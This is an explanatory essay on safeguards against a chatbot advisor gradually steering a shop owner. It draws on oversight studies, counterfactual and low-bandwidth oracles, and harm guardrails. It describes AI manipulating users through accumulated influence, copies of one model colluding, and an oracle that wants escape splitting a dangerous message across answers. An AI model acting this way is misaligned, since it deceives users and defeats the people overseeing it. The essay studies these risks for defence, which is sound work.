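| 1 | Takings are £300 below target. She owes £10,000. | Destination: takings on target by week ten, debt no higher than now. Steps: clear slow stock, open on Sundays from week three, then review prices. Expected: Sundays bring in £150 and cost £90 in wages. Stop if debt passes £10,800, or if takings are more than £200 below forecast two weeks running. |
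| 4 | Sunday brought in £70. | Changed: close on Sundays and open late on Thursdays. Reason: Sunday takings didn't cover the wages. Destination and stopping conditions: unchanged. |
| 7 | Takings are £100 below forecast. | Changed: borrow £2,000 for Christmas stock. Reason: the shelves are too empty for December. Debt in week ten: £12,000 instead of £10,000. This breaks the stopping condition on debt. |

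If she had asked only for the next step, the seventh answer might have been "borrow £2,000 for Christmas stock". With the plan, she can see before she signs that the loan wasn't in the plan and breaks a condition she accepted in week one, though she may still decide to borrow.

This safeguard keeps all of the error correction, because the advisor can change any step. The forecasts also make it harder to redefine success after a failure. If the plan says that Sundays should bring in £150, the advisor can't easily claim in week four that Sundays were really meant to make the shop better known.

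The stopping conditions have to allow for bad luck. If forecasts are typically wrong by £100 and the errors follow a bell curve, takings will be more than £200 below forecast in about 2% of weeks. An owner who stopped after one such week would stop needlessly in about one in five ten-week periods. Waiting for two in a row reduces that to about one in 200, but delays her by a week when something really is wrong.

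The revised plan removes less of the influence, because the advisor can still choose the reason that suits her best. She can compare the two versions to see what changed, but she has to trust the advisor about why. The advisor could also raise the debt by 5% every Friday, so each list should compare the new plan with the first one as well as with last week's.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a similar routine for software agents that work through long tasks. If a plan leaves an important choice open, the agent asks the user about it before starting the work that depends on it. Before reporting back, the agent must review any significant adjustments it made. Events such as a tool failure or five minutes of work trigger these reviews, so the user doesn't have to remember to ask. The shop owner, by contrast, would have to ask for her list of changes every Friday or put a standing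 instruction in the chat.

### Do people notice a bad plan?

A plan protects the owner only if she can spot its flaws. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 248 people used a software agent based on GPT-3.5 for six everyday tasks, such as repaying a credit card and booking a flight. The agent drew up a plan for each task and carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and correct each step, some could do both and some could do neither.

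Neither kind of involvement made people better at judging when to trust the agent. In a currency task, the plan combined two transactions into one step, so the agent always missed one. In the two groups that couldn't edit this plan, 89% and 80% of people trusted it to give the right result.

(The study's scoring is sometimes too harsh. It counted trust in any plan rated below 5 out of 5 as a mistake, including the credit-card plan, which the agent carried out correctly 78% of the time without help.)

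Editing repaired some of the currency plans, raising the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. But it also damaged good plans. The three plans, out of six, that started with the full 5 points averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 after editing. Step-by-step checking clearly helped in one task, a trip to Japan, where the plan was fine but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Among people who couldn't edit that plan, checking raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. Over all six tasks, though, people who could both edit the plan and check each step succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 54% for those who could do neither, and being involved took more mental effort.

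The model is now old, and participants were working on assigned tasks for bonuses of a few pence. The owner knows her shop far better than they knew these tasks. Still, the currency task shows that people can read a whole plan and trust it even though it can't work. The Japan task shows that some errors appear only once people start carrying out the steps, which is a reason to revise the plan as well as read it.

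Later studies also found that showing people more information doesn't guarantee that they'll notice more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that stated a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, much as the revised plan states its destination and forecasts. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents' work on code. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, even though they caught far more defects on some than on others.

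The owner can reduce this problem by deciding in advance which evidence would show that a step has failed. For Sunday opening, that evidence is Sunday's takings minus Sunday's wages, not total takings, which would go up even if every Sunday lost money. The survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that somebody who approves a high-level plan can't catch errors in details the plan doesn't show. It recommends judging oversight by how many errors people detect and how well they recover, rather than by whether the software has an approval button.

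*Cocoa* (2024), the closest test of a plan that changes as results come in, describes a system in which people and an AI agent plan and carry out work together. Participants used the results of finished steps to change the rest of the plan. Many chose to run one step at a time because this gave them finer control and stopped errors from spreading, though two thought it more efficient to let the agent continue on its own. This evidence comes from interviews and from what people said while working, so it is better evidence of why they liked revising a plan than of how much revising improved their results.

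Software carried out the steps in all these studies. To test this properly for the shop, researchers would give some owners a revised plan and others only the next step, then compare their debts as well as their takings.

### Telling the advisor less

The advisor can't adapt to replies it doesn't receive. If the owner opens a new chat every Friday and types in only that week's figures, the advisor has no record of her earlier replies. The predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose also carries nothing over from one question to the next.

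In the shop model, an advisor that forgets earlier weeks may do as well as one that remembers them. If reports are exact, the best step depends only on this week's gap. Even if the typical reporting error is £300, a fresh advisor that always corrects 28% of the reported gap does as well after ten weeks as one that keeps a running estimate, and both typically miss by £190. Each correction equals the estimated gap, so the best estimate of what remains afterwards is zero, which leaves nothing to remember.

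That stops being true when steps take time to work. Suppose the shop is £100 short and every step takes three extra weeks to have an effect. A fresh advisor sees the same £100 gap four Fridays in a row and recommends a £100 correction each time. When all four have taken effect, the shop is £300 over its target.

If a fresh advisor isn't told about the price test, in which prices went up half a notch last week, it also can't use this week's takings to tell whether higher prices help. Touchette and Lloyd's bound implies that information can't improve the correction if it never reaches the advisor.

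In return, the owner removes most of the influence that builds up over the weeks. In the example of the two kinds of owner, an advisor that had seen nine replies got her to accept 79% of its steps. A fresh advisor gets her to accept 50% if nothing in the latest report reveals which kind she is. It can still agree with whatever she says this week, and it keeps any habits it learned in training.

A summary avoids much of the drawback. It would include the starting levels, the goal, the steps so far with their results, and any steps that haven't taken effect yet. It would leave out which arguments the owner liked and how she felt about the loan. She should write it herself, since an advisor that writes the summary can pass whatever it has learned about her to the next chat.

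Some facts about the shop are also facts about her. If she ignored the advice to close on Mondays, she needs to tell the advisor, or it will treat closing on Mondays as something she tried without success. But telling the advisor also reveals what she resists, and it may then try harder to persuade her. She should probably tell it anyway.

Experiments by Luettgau and colleagues and by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that withholding personal information only slightly reduces the advisor's influence in a single conversation. Neither experiment compared a fresh advisor with one that remembers several weeks of replies, so the larger benefit in the example of the two owners is only an argument.

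### Asking a second advisor

The owner could also give the same report to a second AI and act only when the two agree. Suppose again that a quarter of each advisor's steps are exactly backwards and the rest close the gap. Following one advisor, she typically misses by £320 after ten weeks. If the two advisors make their mistakes independently, both are right 56% of the time and both are wrong 6% of the time. They disagree the remaining 38% of the time, and she does nothing. Her typical miss falls to about £160.

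| When one advisor is wrong, how often is the other wrong too? | Typical miss after ten weeks |
|---|---|
| 25% (independent mistakes) | £160 |
| 60% | £210 |
| 100% (identical mistakes) | £320 |

The benefit therefore depends on how different the advisors are, and two chatbots may be more alike than they seem. In *SIM-UT*, playing down the symptoms of an emergency misled medical chatbots built on three different language models. A new chat with the same model is an even weaker check because it tends to make the same mistakes.

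A second advisor using the same model could also share the first one's aims. Bengio and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that copies of one AI system may collude without being programmed to, because they have the same goals. They are writing about superintelligent systems, which would be far more capable than two chatbots advising a shop. But the shop's owner can easily guard against a milder version of the problem by choosing a second model from a different company and not showing it the first advisor's arguments.

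She also needs to decide before asking how she will handle disagreements between advisors. If each advisor has an independent 50% chance of recommending the loan, and she borrows as soon as one does, asking two advisors instead of one raises her chance of borrowing from 50% to 75%. An owner who wants a loan can keep asking until she finds an advisor that agrees.

Allan Brooks's case is encouraging because a different chatbot started to change his mind, but it is one case, and he had already spent weeks convinced. The £160 figure comes only from the model.

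### An oracle that nobody may read

Other proposals change what the advisor gains from its answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes two designs for an *oracle*, an AI that can only answer questions. It assumes a worst case in which the oracle is extremely intelligent, wants to escape human control, and could find an answer that would get its readers to release it.

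A *counterfactual oracle* answers as if nobody will read what it writes. Usually, its makers switch it off without a reward before anyone reads the answer. But occasionally, at random, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle based on how close its prediction was. The oracle therefore gains nothing by manipulating readers, because it gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

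For example, the reward could be

−(actual takings − predicted takings)² after an erasure, and 0 otherwise

The oracle then does best by giving its honest estimate of what takings will be if nobody reads its answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. They used no human readers and instead simulated the effect of reading a prediction. When a prediction counted as read, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero when predictions were erased but not when they were read, as intended.

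The owner couldn't ask this oracle "what should I do next?", because the automatic system needs something to measure. She could instead ask what her takings will be next Friday if she opens late on Thursday. If the system erased the answer, she would still have to open late without seeing it, or there would be nothing to compare the forecast with. If the system erases one answer in ten, she loses only about one forecast every ten weeks.

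Asking the same question repeatedly causes a bigger problem. Suppose she asks every Friday what takings will be in week ten, and an erasure hides week three's answer. She still reads the answers from weeks four to ten and acts on them, which changes the takings that determine the reward for week three's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against a similar mistake. They say people mustn't put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle's prediction might account for the effects of people reading the second's answer.

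The simplest solution is to ask only about things that will be settled before the next question. If she asks weekly, she can ask about next Friday but not about week ten. The oracle would correctly predict that a loan will raise next week's takings, but its forecast wouldn't cover the repayments. This design removes the reward for influencing her, but it doesn't show her the long-term results of her decisions.

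*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) applies a related idea to agents. The agent works out the best action in a model of the world that deliberately differs from the real one, then takes it in the real world. One of Holtman's designs lets people keep improving the agent's goal through a terminal and suppresses the agent's incentive to manipulate them. This is also a repeated exchange, but Holtman argues for the design mathematically and hasn't tested it on people.

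### Sixteen safe answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, can choose only from a list of answers that people consider safe. For the shop, the list might contain sixteen steps, including "cut prices by 5%", "give up the storeroom" and "order three months' stock".

The limit needn't reduce error correction much. Suppose the sixteen answers in the shop model are corrections spaced £50 apart, from −£375 to +£375. The nearest one is almost always within £25 of the ideal correction, so the typical miss rises only from £100 to about £101. But the list can't help with anything its author didn't think of, such as roadworks.

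It also removes all influence through wording, because "step 7" can't come with a story about a similar shop. But it rules out explanations too, and a good explanation would help her reject bad steps.

A list of options that is safe when the AI picks once may be unsafe when it picks twice. Giving up the storeroom is fine, and so is ordering three months' stock, but doing both leaves the owner with nowhere to put the boxes. One choice from sixteen options carries 4 bits, so ten choices carry 40 bits, or 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) possible sequences. Checking them all at one per second would take about 35,000 years. The owner could check all 256 pairs in an afternoon, which would catch the storeroom problem but not a danger that arises only from a combination of five choices.

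Armstrong and O'Rourke insist that an oracle's reward must depend only on its next answer, because an oracle rewarded for the results of a whole series could give answers that are each safe but dangerous together. Using a new oracle for every question doesn't solve this if people ask the next question before settling the last reward. In their example, people consider messages of up to 5 bits safe but need a 10-bit answer, so they get half from each of two oracles. If nobody can check the first half before the second arrives, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both gain from it. People should therefore check and reward each answer before asking the next question.

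This rule works well for a price change, which the owner can judge within a week, but poorly for a loan, because she won't know for months whether the advice was good. The rule removes the oracle's incentive to assemble a harmful series of recommendations, though recommendations can still combine to cause harm by accident.

### A guardrail that withholds answers

Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 to use their Scientist AI as a *guardrail* that estimates the chance that another system's next action will cause harm and blocks the action if the chance is too high. People can't define harm perfectly, so the guardrail checks the action against several plausible readings of the definition and blocks it if it is too likely to cause harm under any one of them.

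In the 2026 paper, the guardrail also covers the predictor's own answers. It compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if the system withholds it. (An event with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9.) If releasing the answer would multiply the odds by at least a set factor, the system gives no prediction.

The rule's harm estimate can include harm that happens much later, and the guardrail may have access to earlier questions, but the threshold applies only to what the current answer adds. Suppose the shop has a 10% chance of closing within a year without any advice, and the guardrail withholds every answer that multiplies the odds of closure by 1.25 or more. Ten answers that each multiply the odds by 1.2 will all pass. Together they multiply the odds by about 6.2, which raises the chance of closure to 41%.

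Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many answers, each acceptable on its own, could together exceed the separate limit they set for everything the system releases over time. Their safety argument therefore also requires that, even with perfectly honest predictions, the whole series of answers stays within that limit. Developers have to check or assume this for each use.

One remedy the paper suggests is a risk budget shared among the answers. If the answers over the ten Fridays may together multiply the odds of closure by at most 1.25, a single answer that multiplies them by 1.2 uses about four fifths of the budget. The guardrail would then withhold almost every later answer that adds any risk. The paper leaves the details of such budgets to future work.

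The paper's example of gradual influence is a mental-health chatbot that makes users more vulnerable over many conversations. This would require the guardrail to misjudge one dangerous reply after another. To illustrate how unlikely that is, the paper supposes 10,000 independent misjudgements, each with a 1% chance. The chance of all of them happening is 1 in 10^20,000, though the paper's theorem doesn't assume independence. The shop has less protection because the argument concerns harms that take many mistakes or very large ones, while one bad loan may be enough to close a shop. A guardrail that underestimates the danger of debt would also repeat that mistake every Friday.

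The guardrail reduces adaptive influence only when it leads to a harm that somebody has listed. If the list includes bankruptcy but not dependence on the advisor, the guardrail lets through advice that makes the owner dependent. It also doesn't show her where the answers it lets through are leading.

Withholding answers also reduces error correction somewhat. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) tested several guardrails on a simulated agent that had to choose between actions, some of them deadly. One guardrail tended to overestimate harm and rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With a less cautious setting, the same guardrail usually underestimated the harm of actions that had a 50% chance of being harmful.

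The 2026 paper assumes that silence is the cautious choice and says that cases where silence is risky need separate analysis. The shop may well be such a case. If its gaps grow by a factor of 1.2 every week, an owner who gets no answer falls further behind.

### What the owner can set up herself

Few of these safeguards have faced a test with people, and none of the tests followed somebody who acted on advice for ten weeks.

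| Safeguard | Error correction | Adaptive influence | Shows the destination? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan revised every Friday | Keeps all of it | Removes little, but exposes changes | Yes | Related designs tested on people overseeing software agents |
| Fresh advisor each Friday | Loses a lot if steps are slow or their effects unknown | Removes most of what builds up over the weeks | No | Argued for |
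| Summary written by the owner | Keeps most of it | Removes part of what builds up | Only if it includes the plan | Argued for; withholding personal details tested on people |
| Second advisor | Improves it if the mistakes differ | Removes some if she sets a rule for disagreements | No | Argued for; one well-known case |
| Counterfactual oracle | Gives forecasts, not steps | Removes the reward for it | Only until the next question | Argued for; simulation without people |
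| Low-bandwidth oracle | Keeps most of it for listed steps | Removes influence through wording | No | Argued for |
| Guardrail | Loses what it withholds | Removes only what leads to a listed harm | No | Argued for; simulation without people |

The owner can arrange a revised plan, a summary and a second advisor with ordinary chatbots. She can combine them, for example by giving the second advisor the plan and her summary and asking what is missing. She can write her own list of sixteen steps, but she can't control what the advisor's training rewarded. She depends on the developers for the oracles and the guardrail, and she can't easily check from her chats whether they built the advisor as they say.
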